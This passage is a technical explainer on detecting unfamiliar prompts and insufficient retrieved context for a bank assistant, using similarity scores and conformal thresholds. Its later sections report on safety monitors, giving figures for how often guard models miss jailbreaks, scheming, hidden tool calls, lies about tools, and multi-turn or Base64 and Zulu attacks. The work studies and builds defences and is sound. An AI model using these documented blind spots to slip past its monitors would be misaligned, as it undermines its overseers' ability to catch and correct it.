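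P(*d* | *q*) = exp(*s*(*q*, *d*)) / Σ exp(*s*(*q*, *d*′)),

where the sum runs over the passages *d*′ in a batch. Adding the same constant to all the scores of one question leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training of this kind therefore teaches the model to rank passages for each question, and puts little constraint on how high the best score should be.

Questions also differ from passages in length, wording and sentence form, and some systems even use separate embedding models for the two. Their vectors can then occupy different regions. As an illustration, take vectors with four coordinates, of which the first marks questions, the second marks passages, the third stands for parental leave and the fourth for overdrafts:

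- a question about leave: (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0)
- a passage about leave: (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0)
- a passage about overdrafts: (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8)

The question and the passage that fits it perfectly have a cosine of 0.64. Two passages about leave have a cosine of 1, and the two passages on unrelated subjects have a cosine of 0.36. If the bank compared passages with each other to set a threshold of, say, 0.9, the assistant would decline every question. A Mahalanobis distance fitted to the passages would fail in the same way, because every question lies 0.6 away from them in a coordinate where the passages don't vary.

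The typical similarity also depends on the embedding model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports the best cosine similarity between each of 1,000 questions and its retrieved texts, using the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The values ranged from −0.165 to 0.918, with a mean of 0.280. That mean counts 320 failed searches as 0, so the other 680 averaged about 0.41. A threshold of 0.7 copied from a system with another embedding model would reject most of these questions, including ones with a good source.

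### Testing a question against known in-scope questions

The remedy is to compare a question's similarity to the collection with the similarities of other questions that the collection can answer, since these questions lie in the same region. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?*, turned this into a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether an observation is consistent with a given distribution.

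1. They collect *n* in-scope questions, ones that the collection is known to answer. If there are none, they prompt a language model with each chunk to write a question and its answer.
2. For each of these questions they compute a statistic *t* that is larger the less familiar the question is. The simplest is −*s*₁.
3. For a new question *q* they compute *t*(*q*) and then
   *p* = 1 − (1 + the number of in-scope questions with *t* ≤ *t*(*q*)) / (1 + *n*).
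4. The system declines if *p* is at most α, for which they use 0.05.

In the handbook example with *n* = 199, 185 in-scope questions have a similarity at least as high as that of the question about carrying over days, so its *p* is 1 − 186/200 = 0.07, and the assistant answers. The ibuprofen question has *p* = 0, and the assistant declines. The contractor question has *p* = 0.65, an ordinary value for an in-scope question.

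With α = 0.05, the test should decline about 5% of in-scope questions. With this version of the formula, it declines slightly more, an average of 11 in 200 when *n* = 199 and 2 in 20 when *n* = 19. The difference matters only for very small samples. The guarantee no longer holds if the in-scope questions are synthetic, as Li and colleagues note.

For a single statistic, *p* increases with similarity, so the test ranks questions in the same order as the raw score and has the same AUROC. The test also gives an interpretable threshold, because a cutoff on *p* corresponds to a target false-positive rate.

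They compared seven statistics. Besides the best similarity, the *k*-th best and the mean of the top *k*, they tried the entropy of the retrieval probabilities and an energy score,

*t* = −log(exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₖ)).

The last two compute a separate *p* for each of the *k* closest chunks and combine them by the standard methods of Fisher and Simes. The energy score and the mean had AUROCs within 0.002 of each other in all 13 comparisons. This is expected when the *k* scores lie close together, because the logarithm in the energy score is then nearly the mean plus a constant.

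The experiments used one collection of 18 English medical textbooks and another of abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For the textbooks, the in-scope questions came from US medical licensing exams. For the abstracts, they came from PubMedQA, a set of research questions based on abstracts. Questions from the other datasets counted as out of scope. Each test used 300 in-scope and 300 out-of-scope questions, with *k* = 32, and the AUROCs are averages over ten runs.

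| Out-of-scope questions | Textbooks, best similarity | Textbooks, energy | PubMed, best similarity | PubMed, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, medical subjects | 0.854 | 0.860 | 0.744 | 0.687 |
| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 0.946 | 0.949 | 0.829 | 0.744 |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 0.968 | 0.974 | 0.657 | 0.582 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 0.962 | 0.957 | in scope | in scope |
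| TruthfulQA without health questions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| WikiQA (general knowledge) | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

General questions are easy to detect and medical ones are much harder, as with far and near shift in hidden states. The best similarity was clearly ahead on PubMed, perhaps because a research question based on one abstract matches that abstract closely and the other 31 only loosely.

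The medical rows are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues define a question as out of scope if the collection can't raise the chance of a correct answer, but they label whole datasets as in or out of scope. PubMed abstracts probably answer many of the BioASQ questions. If so, a detector that accepts those questions is right, and the low AUROC is partly due to labeling errors. On the textbooks, some of the 0.968 may come from differences in form between exam questions and research questions.

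Five standard outlier detectors did worse than the energy score on every dataset in the textbook test. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.770 on the MMLU questions and 0.718 on CommonsenseQA. Converting a score to a *p*-value can't change its AUROC, so the energy score's advantage comes from the similarities to the documents, not from the significance test. Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rate the relevance of the retrieved passages. On PubMedQA this gave an AUROC of 0.209, so GPT-4 usually rated the passages as more relevant to the supposedly out-of-scope questions. They suspect that GPT-4 failed to produce sensible numbers, but the result may instead be another sign that a textbook can help answer a research question.

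With synthetic questions in place of real ones, the best similarity caught 99.9% of the TruthfulQA questions on the textbooks and 99.6% on PubMed, the same as before to one decimal place. Those questions are far from both collections, so this is weak evidence about questions closer to them. MedCPT, trained on biomedical searches, led to the best answers on the licensing exam but was the worst of six embedding models at detecting out-of-scope questions. An operator therefore can't assume that the model with the best retrieval also gives the best familiarity score.

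The bank could use the same statistics to check whether its help centre still matches what customers ask. Li and colleagues compare a batch of recent questions with a batch of in-scope ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions of *t*. With 50 questions in each batch, a gap above about 0.27 is significant at the 5% level. In 500 repetitions, the test always detected a batch in which 30% of the questions came from CommonsenseQA, but MMLU questions had to make up at least 60% of the batch to be detected every time.

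### Measuring distance in fewer directions

*Knowing When Not to Answer* runs principal component analysis on the document embeddings and projects each question onto a few of the resulting directions. It chooses either the directions in which the documents vary most or, using a t-test, those in which in-scope and out-of-scope questions differ most. One of its detectors takes a majority vote among the training questions within a fixed radius of the new question, and rejects the new question if no training questions fall within it. Unlike the goodness-of-fit test, the t-test and the vote both need examples of out-of-scope questions.

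The study covers 16 domains and uses questions from other domains as the out-of-scope class, so it mostly tests far shift. Its high-stakes collections are about COVID-19 vaccines and substance use. The table gives accuracies for four detectors. The last two use directions chosen by the t-test.

| Detector | Directions | COVID-19 | Substance use | MS MARCO (web searches) | COVID-19, 4chan messages |
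|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 768 | 0.990 | 0.800 | 0.921 | 0.761 |
| Nearest neighbours, *k* = 3 | 768 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.935 | 0.706 |
| Vote within a radius | about 13 | 0.985 | 0.944 | 0.876 | 0.761 |
| Support vector machine | about 136 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.935 | 0.607 |

The plain neighbour score is hard to beat on the ordinary questions. The Mahalanobis distance did poorly on substance use, probably because that collection has only 629 questions, fewer than the 768 coordinates.

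The last column uses 201 messages that users of the forum 4chan sent to a real vaccine chatbot in a coordinated attack. The researchers sorted these messages by hand into answerable and unanswerable. Three other detectors in the study all have an accuracy of exactly 0.766 on them. This would happen if 77% of the messages were unanswerable and each detector rejected every message, so accuracies near 0.76 may reflect no skill.

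A further test used 150 in-scope questions and 150 out-of-scope questions from 4chan. A Gaussian mixture detector caught 48 of the out-of-scope questions, while GPT-4o, asked to judge them directly, caught 89. The detector took 26 microseconds per question and GPT-4o took 3.2 seconds. Human raters found answers to the out-of-scope questions less relevant than answers to the in-scope ones (4.37 against 4.71 out of 5) but about equally correct (4.38 against 4.43).

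### Best score or gap

Software for building retrieval systems, such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, lets operators apply a fixed threshold to the similarities. Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *The Magnitude Mirage*, tested how well the highest similarity predicts whether the search succeeded, meaning at least one relevant document was in the top 25. They used 11 retrievers and 28 datasets in three groups. BEIR requires only matching by meaning, TEMPO adds conditions about time, and BRIGHT requires reasoning to see why a document is relevant. The table lists AUROCs for four of the retrievers, with the gap measured as *s*₁ − *s*₂₅.

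| Retriever | BEIR, best | BEIR, gap | TEMPO, best | TEMPO, gap | BRIGHT, best | BRIGHT, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 0.701 | 0.695 | 0.472 | 0.526 | 0.611 | 0.622 |
| BGE | 0.749 | 0.805 | 0.626 | 0.701 | 0.538 | 0.608 |
| Qwen | 0.698 | 0.787 | 0.536 | 0.661 | 0.571 | 0.653 |
| ReasonIR (trained for reasoning) | 0.621 | 0.626 | 0.544 | 0.638 | 0.520 | 0.611 |

On the harder datasets, the best similarity was nearly useless. A document on the right subject but from the wrong year gets a high score, just as the parental-leave chunk does for contractors. The gap did better for nearly every retriever. Other measures of the scores' spread, such as standard deviation, did about as well, so it matters little which one an operator picks.

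They also gave the top five documents for 1,384 BRIGHT questions to Qwen3.6-27B and had GPT-4o mark the answers. Accuracy was 63.5% when the system answered every question, 65.8% when it answered only the 10% with the highest best similarity, and 74.1% when it answered only the 10% with the largest gap. For one retriever, the best similarity ranked the questions worse than chance, with an AUROC reliably below 0.5.

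The gap takes no extra computation and is an improvement, but an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.7 on hard questions is still weak. The gap also measures whether one document stands out in the search, which doesn't establish that the document contains the answer. The contractor question has a large gap because the parental-leave chunk stands out from the rest of the handbook.

### On-topic questions with no answer in the collection

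Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, tested the contractor type of question directly, as a side experiment in a study of retrieval on small devices. They used a collection of 950 SQuAD 2.0 passages with 100 answerable questions, 100 unanswerable ones on the same topics, and 100 about things outside the collection. They compared three scores for telling answerable from unanswerable on-topic questions. The third is the margin between a small question-answering model's rating of the answer it marks in a passage and its rating of "no answer". They repeated the comparison on 1,000 web-search questions from MS MARCO.

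| Score | AUROC on SQuAD 2.0 | AUROC on MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Reranker | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| No-answer margin | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The reranker was trained on MS MARCO and the question-answering model on SQuAD 2.0, and each did best on its own data. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis conclude that no scorer can be assumed to transfer and that operators must calibrate on their own domain. The SQuAD results may also overstate the margin's advantage, since the question-answering model was trained on the same kind of unanswerable question. If the SQuAD figures come from the 200 on-topic questions, their sampling error is about 0.04, and the difference between 0.69 and 0.63 is too small to rely on.

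The language model in the same experiment, Qwen2.5-3B, declined 99% of the questions from outside the collection without using any score. It declined only 66% of the on-topic unanswerable questions, and it wrongly declined 13% of the answerable ones. So this model already handled the questions that a retrieval score detects best, at least when the retrieved passages were unrelated to the question. A score could still save the computation needed to generate an answer, and it might help with a model that is more likely to answer from memory.

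Training can make the distance more discriminating on near-topic questions. In *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Shankar, Wong and colleagues (2025) built a detector for a women's health assistant. Their reference set contains questions instead of documents, which avoids the mismatch between queries and documents. ChatGPT wrote the questions from clinical guidelines, and the researchers selected 100,000 representative ones. For each, they generated a hard out-of-scope counterpart by replacing its medical terms with those of another specialty, such as "uterus" with "prostate", and keeping its structure. Easy out-of-scope questions came from MedMCQA and SQuAD.

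A small network maps each question's embedding to 256 numbers and then to a single number, the energy. Training lowers the energy for in-scope questions and raises it for the others. This learned score has little in common with the formula in the goodness-of-fit test besides the name. The baselines were an ordinary two-class classifier on the same network and the similarity to the five nearest reference questions.

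| Detector | AUROC, hard questions | Average error rate, hard questions | AUROC, easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned energy | 0.961 | 7.3% | above 0.98 |
| Classifier | 0.949 | 10.2% | above 0.98 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.855 | over 42% | above 0.998 |

The neighbour score needs no training and performed best on easy questions. On hard questions, its error rate is close to chance (50%), even though its AUROC is respectable. Shankar and colleagues set the thresholds on validation data, and the neighbour threshold was evidently poorly suited to the hard questions.

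The trained detectors did worse on kinds of question that were missing from their training data. When trained without hard questions, the classifier had an AUROC of only 0.577 to 0.586 on them, far below the untrained neighbour score. When trained only on hard questions, both detectors had AUROCs below 0.80 on easy ones and accepted nearly all of them at the 95% threshold. An operator who can't anticipate the near misses may be better off with the neighbour score, as in the comparison between distances and probes.

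The hard questions are also easier than the contractor question in one respect, because a question about the prostate contains a word that women's health guidelines rarely use, whereas a handbook may mention contractors on many pages. The test questions came from the same generator as the training questions, so 0.961 is probably an upper limit for real near misses.

### Judging whether the retrieved text suffices

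Instead of measuring distance, a system can read the retrieved text and decide whether it answers the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in it. The definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can apply it to live questions. For the question "Which country does Ali live in?", the text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The parental-leave chunk is insufficient for the contractor question, but adding the sentence that excludes contractors would make it sufficient.

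In one study, people labeled whether the context was enough to answer the question in 115 difficult pairs, many of which mentioned the right names without containing the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with 93.0% of the labels. A smaller model, FLAMe, agreed with 87.8%, and checking whether the text contained the known correct answer matched 80.9%. Similarity scores have reached AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8 on the same kind of decision. Accuracy and AUROC aren't directly comparable, but a model that reads the text can use a single word that settles the question, which a cosine similarity would mostly miss.

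A system that declined whenever the context was insufficient would withhold many correct answers. The models that Joren and colleagues tested, all from 2024, answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Sometimes they knew the answer from training, filled in a missing step, or guessed right on a yes-or-no question. Joren and colleagues fed the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence into a logistic regression and let the system answer only when the combined score was high enough. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the accuracy of the answers given by more than 10% for Gemma 27B on one dataset at the strictest settings. It did not help the same model on MuSiQue, where the regression gave the sufficiency label no weight.

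The results also suggest that a separate check is useful, because adding retrieved text made the models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of the drop is desirable, since the text made many questions answerable, but all the models often gave wrong answers when the context was insufficient.

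Newer models do better on this point. *DeclineCraft* (2026), an abstention benchmark covering 40 combinations of models and settings, reports that they correctly declined an average of 17.1% of unanswerable questions without retrieval and 56.4% with a single search. The share of answerable questions they attempted also rose, from 90.6% to 97.3%. Repeated searching lowered correct abstention to 46.4%, perhaps because each search adds more text that looks relevant. Among configurations that attempted at least 95% of answerable questions, the best, Gemma 4 31B, declined 83.3% of the unanswerable ones, leaving one in six for another check to catch.

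Measuring any such check requires knowing which contexts are sufficient, and a common shortcut often gives wrong labels. Search benchmarks come with lists of relevant documents, and many researchers treat a context as insufficient if it contains none of them. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, tested this shortcut on 858 questions from conversations, with four retrievers of increasing quality. A language model, phi-4, read each set of five retrieved documents and judged whether they supported the reference answer. Of the contexts labeled insufficient by the shortcut, phi-4 also judged 68% insufficient with the weakest retriever but only 10% with the strongest, because good retrievers find the answer in documents that nobody had marked as relevant. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from another company, checked a sample without seeing the labels and found a similar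 fall, from 70% to 21%.

A third model's answers support this. Qwen3-4B answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly when the shortcut classified the context as insufficient but phi-4 classified it as sufficient. It answered 23% to 30% correctly when both classified the context as insufficient, and 1% with no documents.

The choice of labels changes which detector seems best. Qwen3-4B's own estimate that a question is answerable had an AUROC near chance under the shortcut labels with the strongest retriever, and 0.72 under the content-based labels. Under the shortcut labels, the best detector of insufficient context appeared to be a retrieval score, which involves no reading of the documents. This casts some doubt on results that define success by lists of relevant documents, including those of Holdcroft and colleagues, although their work predicts whether the search succeeds and makes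 no claim about whether the context is sufficient.

Sufficiency raters need another model call for each question, whereas the similarity has already been computed. Small raters are also too lenient. When Kochergin and Konovalov paired questions with documents retrieved for a different conversation, four models with 3 to 8 billion weights rated between 7% and 31% of these contexts sufficient, compared with 0% and 4% for two models with 14 billion. The raters also saw the reference answer, which a live system doesn't have. If the language model is open, a probe on its hidden states, like the directions that Lavi and colleagues trained, makes the same judgement with almost no extra computation but needs labelled examples. For a closed model, it is sensible to use the similarity to filter out questions from other domains and call the rater only for those that pass.

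Neither check detects a passage that is on topic, complete and wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) constructs such cases by taking a passage that answers the question and replacing the answer with a plausible false one. Its tests treat abstaining as the correct behaviour. The altered passage has nearly the same embedding as the original, so its similarity to the query stays high. The context also counts as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition because it still supports a plausible answer. A bank creates the same situation by accident if it leaves last year's fee table in its help centre.

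## Setting the threshold and handling harmless new prompts

The bank sets the threshold for flagging a prompt with familiar prompts that it did not use to fit the mean and covariance, because the distances of prompts used in the fit are too small. Suppose it holds out 199 customer questions and accepts a false alarm rate of 5%. It then flags any new prompt whose distance is greater than the tenth largest of the 199 distances.

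### The conformal p-value

The conformal p-value turns the same rule into a number between 0 and 1, much as the goodness-of-fit test by Li and colleagues does for retrieval scores. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give the standard formula:

*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as large as *d*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1)

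The system flags the prompt if *p* ≤ 0.05. If exactly one of the 199 held-out questions scores at least as high as the ibuprofen question, the ibuprofen question has *p* = 2/200 = 0.01, so the system flags it.

If a new prompt comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10/200, or 5%, chance of being among the ten highest. This guarantee doesn't require Gaussian vectors or a good covariance estimate. A poor estimate lowers the share of unfamiliar prompts the system detects, but the false alarm rate stays at 5%.

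That rate is an average over all the held-out sets the bank might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the average may not hold for the single set someone has, which could be an unlucky one. For one set, the true false alarm rate follows a beta distribution, whose spread depends on *n*. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) allows for an unlucky set by lowering the cutoff on *p* until the rate stays under the target with a chosen probability. The table applies both results to a 5% target.

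| Held-out prompts | Smallest possible *p* | True false alarm rate for nine sets in ten, cutoff 0.05 | Cutoff that keeps the rate under 5% with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 2% to 9% | 0.02 |
| 199 | 0.005 | 3% to 8% | 0.03 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 4% to 6% | 0.041 |
| 4,999 | 0.0002 | 4.5% to 5.5% | 0.046 |

The guarantee covers only false alarms. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), which calibrates a detector in this way, notes that how well it rejects unfamiliar inputs depends on the score. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), a conformal threshold with a 1% target cut the false positives of a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4 from 4.0% to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, false positives fell from 1.5% to 0.1% and recall from 88.7% to 56.4%. The study attributes the overshoot below the target to the classifier's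 coarse scores, which leave few places to put a threshold. Distances rarely tie, so they avoid this problem.

The guarantee also fails if live prompts differ from the held-out ones. In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested this guarantee on two medical language models, using a score based on how many neurons they could switch off before the answer changed. The false alarm rate stayed below the cutoff at every setting up to 0.5 in the eye-care model, but exceeded it at some of the higher settings in the mental-health model.

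Their method also avoids having to choose a single layer. They compute a p-value at each of three layers and combine them with a rule that preserves the guarantee even though the layers are correlated. One such rule multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of layers, and another doubles the average. If the bank's three layers give p-values of 0.20, 0.04 and 0.01, the first rule gives 0.03 and flags the prompt, while the second gives 0.17 and doesn't. The first rule suits unfamiliar prompts that stand out at only one layer.

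### How many flags are right

Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 prompts a day, and 1% of them are unfamiliar. A detector that catches 95% of these and has a 5% false alarm rate produces 95 true flags and 495 false ones. Only 16% of its flags are right, although the detector looks excellent by the usual measures.

A stricter threshold helps, at the cost of missed prompts. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, the same detector gives these results:

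| False alarm rate | Unfamiliar prompts caught | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 83% | 83 | 99 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 58 | 10 | 85% |

Near shift is harder to detect. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance with LLaMA-7B flagged only 43% of the unfamiliar banking requests. At that rate, 43 correct flags would come with 495 false ones, so 8% of the flags would be correct.

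When a person has to review each flag, the bank may prefer to limit the share of flags that are wrong. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, applied to conformal p-values, keeps this share at or below a chosen level *q* on average. The bank sorts the day's *m* p-values, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most *kq*/*m*, and flags the *k* prompts with the smallest p-values. To flag 60 of 10,000 prompts with *q* = 0.1, the sixtieth smallest p-value must be at most 0.0006, and p-values that small require at least 1,666 held-out questions. The procedure needs the whole batch, so it suits an end-of-day review queue better than live decisions.

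### New but harmless

Some of the prompts behind the 95 true flags will be answerable and harmless, such as a customer's question about overdraft fees written in Swahili, so the assistant should not refuse all of them.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* measured this problem with MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark from May 2026. Existing guard models were trained on most known kinds of failure, so testing them can't show how a monitor handles a new kind. The researchers instead trained their own guard models on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, keeping seven kinds of failure out of the training data. They used a language model to check that the data contained almost no examples of those seven kinds. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 2,160 safe conversations of the familiar kind.

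They fitted a mean and covariance to the guard model's last-token activations on safe training conversations, then added a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance to the model's own score. They chose the largest multiple that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, which required no examples of the new failures. The table gives the share of conversations flagged with Gemma 2 9B.

| Test conversations | Guard model | Guard model and distance |
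|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Advice meant to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average of the above | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% |

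The two averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard model already caught. Over the seven new kinds of failure alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 38.1%. The gain also depends on the threshold, as the distance raised the reported average by 1.2 points at a 0.5% false alarm rate and by 12.2 points at 2%. An appendix gives 43.1% instead of 44.8% for the 1% setting, so differences of a point or two mean little.

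In the Swahili test, the monitor flagged nearly all of the 500 safe conversations that the researchers had machine-translated, while still meeting its 1% false alarm target on familiar conversations. Similarly, if 2% of a bank's customers write in Polish, its detector could flag every one of them and still meet an overall false alarm target of 5%.

Adding 20 of the Swahili conversations to the reference set cut the false alarm rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. A small addition can have this effect because it raises the estimated variance in the direction in which the new prompts differ, which shrinks the distance of later prompts that differ in the same way. For the same reason, a few stray medical questions in the reference set can keep the ibuprofen question from being flagged.

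Harmful prompts in Swahili also get the smaller distance. MOOD contains no unsafe Swahili conversations, so the result doesn't show how many the monitor would still catch.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) found the same confusion in JailDAM, a detector for models that read images and text. JailDAM learns only from harmless inputs. When the researchers added harmless data from new fields, such as questions about medical images, precision (the share of flags that were right) fell from 0.949 to 0.569, while recall stayed near 0.95.

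Their remedy is a contrastive score that uses harmless and harmful examples instead of correct and wrong answers, so a prompt far from both no longer counts as harmful by default. Rebuilding JailDAM this way raised its AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915 on a harder mixture of data. However, contrastive detectors can miss new attacks. The researchers' detectors failed on attacks that unfold over several turns until the researchers added 5 to 10 examples of such attacks.

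### Responding to a flag

Because only 16% of flags are correct, refusing every flagged prompt would turn away 495 customers with ordinary questions each day. The assistant can instead respond in a way that does less harm when a flag is wrong.

- **Ask for clarification.** This suits short or vague prompts. If someone types "Can I bring them in?", the assistant can ask what they want to bring, and score the longer prompt.
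- **Search.** The assistant can look the question up in the help centre and answer if a passage covers it. The check on whether the retrieved text suffices then matters more than the distance. A search would help with a new savings account that the help centre describes but the reference set doesn't yet cover.
- **Hand over to a person.** At two minutes per flag, 590 flags a day take almost 20 hours of staff time. At a 1% false alarm rate, the 182 flags take about six.

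The bank can also respond differently depending on the p-value. It might search when *p* is between 0.001 and 0.05, and hand over or decline when *p* is 0.001 or less. A p-value that low is possible only with at least 999 held-out questions. A tiny *p* means only that the prompt is very unusual, so a system that must guard against harm still needs a separate safety check.

### Keeping the reference set current

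A reviewer can add flagged prompts to the reference set if they are harmless and within the assistant's job. Off-topic prompts, such as the question about ibuprofen, should be left out.

The reviewer should not add these wrongly flagged familiar questions to the held-out set, because they all scored above the threshold. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 held-out questions lie above the threshold, a false alarm rate of 5%, and the bank adds 100 of these. Now 150 of 1,100 lie above it, so to return to 5% the bank has to raise the threshold until only 55 do. The true false alarm rate drops to about 1.8%, and the system misses more unfamiliar prompts than the bank intended. The held-out set should come from a random sample of all recent prompts, flagged or not.

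Such a sample will contain a few off-topic questions, which also push the threshold up. Bashari and colleagues tested this on image data with a target false alarm rate of 1%. When 3% of the held-out set were outliers, the false alarm rate was only 0.5%, and a clean set would have let the detector catch about 1.5 times as many outliers. Deleting the highest-scoring 3% also removed familiar examples, which raised the false alarm rate to 2.7%. Their solution was to have someone check the 50 highest-scoring examples and remove only the confirmed outliers. This brought the false alarm rate to 1.0% and recovered nearly all of the lost detection. The bank could easily check 50 questions.

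The topics customers ask about also change. If the bank launches a savings account and 5% of prompts are about it, the detector might flag them all, which adds about 475 flags a day. A jump in the daily number of flags is therefore an early sign that the reference set is out of date. Fisher's method can test for such a change, but it assumes that the p-values it combines are independent, and the conformal p-values of a day's prompts all depend on the same held-out scores. Bates and colleagues show that when the batch is three times as large as the held-out set, a Fisher test with a nominal error rate of 5% raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison of two batches, which Li and colleagues used for retrieval scores, allows for the chance variation in both.

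After a model update, the old vectors can't be reused, because the new model computes different ones for the same text. The bank has to run every reference and held-out prompt through the new model, then refit the mean, covariance and threshold, so it should store the text of the prompts as well as their vectors.

Adding prompts to the reference set can also stop the score from flagging other unfamiliar prompts. With a single Gaussian, adding 20 Swahili prompts lowers the distance of any prompt that differs from the reference set in the same direction, whatever its content. Using a separate mean for the new group or a nearest-neighbour score limits the effect to prompts close to the added ones. The bank can check for this by keeping a fixed collection of off-topic prompts, separate from the ones it used to choose the layer, and rescoring it after every change. If more of them pass than before,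 the addition has made the reference set too broad.

### A guard model that updates itself

Reviewing flags by hand is slow, so Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the step from flag to update in *AdaptiveGuard*, a safety filter for assistants such as the one run by Transurban, a toll-road company. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The filter also averages a prompt's token vectors from the second-to-last layer and computes the Mahalanobis distance from that average to the mean of each class. If both distances are large, the filter flags the prompt and is updated by training a small set of added weights on it.

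The test of the detector used 1,050 jailbreak prompts of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts. The filter had been trained with an extra objective to separate other jailbreaks from ordinary text, so the distance depended on training. The detector caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks.

These figures imply that it flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts, rather than the 1% expected from a threshold at the 99th percentile of familiar scores. Yang and colleagues took that percentile from the same training prompts they used to estimate the means and covariance, which probably made the scores, and therefore the threshold, too low. More than half of the test prompts were jailbreaks. If only 1% were, as in the bank's example, about 22% of the flags would be correct.

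The filter reached its best detection rate on further attacks of the same type after training on a median of two flagged prompts, while versions of LlamaGuard, a larger safety filter, needed four. Attacks in Base64 or Zulu took longer. After the updates, the filter's F1 score on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts was still about 85%, compared with 80% for the best LlamaGuard model.

However, every prompt in the update experiments was a jailbreak that the detector had flagged correctly. In live use, the detector would also flag harmless prompts, and at 22% precision these would outnumber the flagged attacks by more than three to one. If the system trained on all the flagged prompts as unsafe, it would learn to block ordinary customers. MOOD added harmless flagged prompts to the reference set, while AdaptiveGuard trains on flagged prompts as attacks. The distance score doesn't show whether a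 flagged prompt is harmless or an attack, so a person or a separate safety check has to sort the flagged prompts before any update.

Updating the model's weights also changes the vectors the filter uses to compute distances. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the method does not refit the means, covariance or threshold after an update. A system that learns from each flag would have to refit them regularly to keep its false alarm rate near the target.
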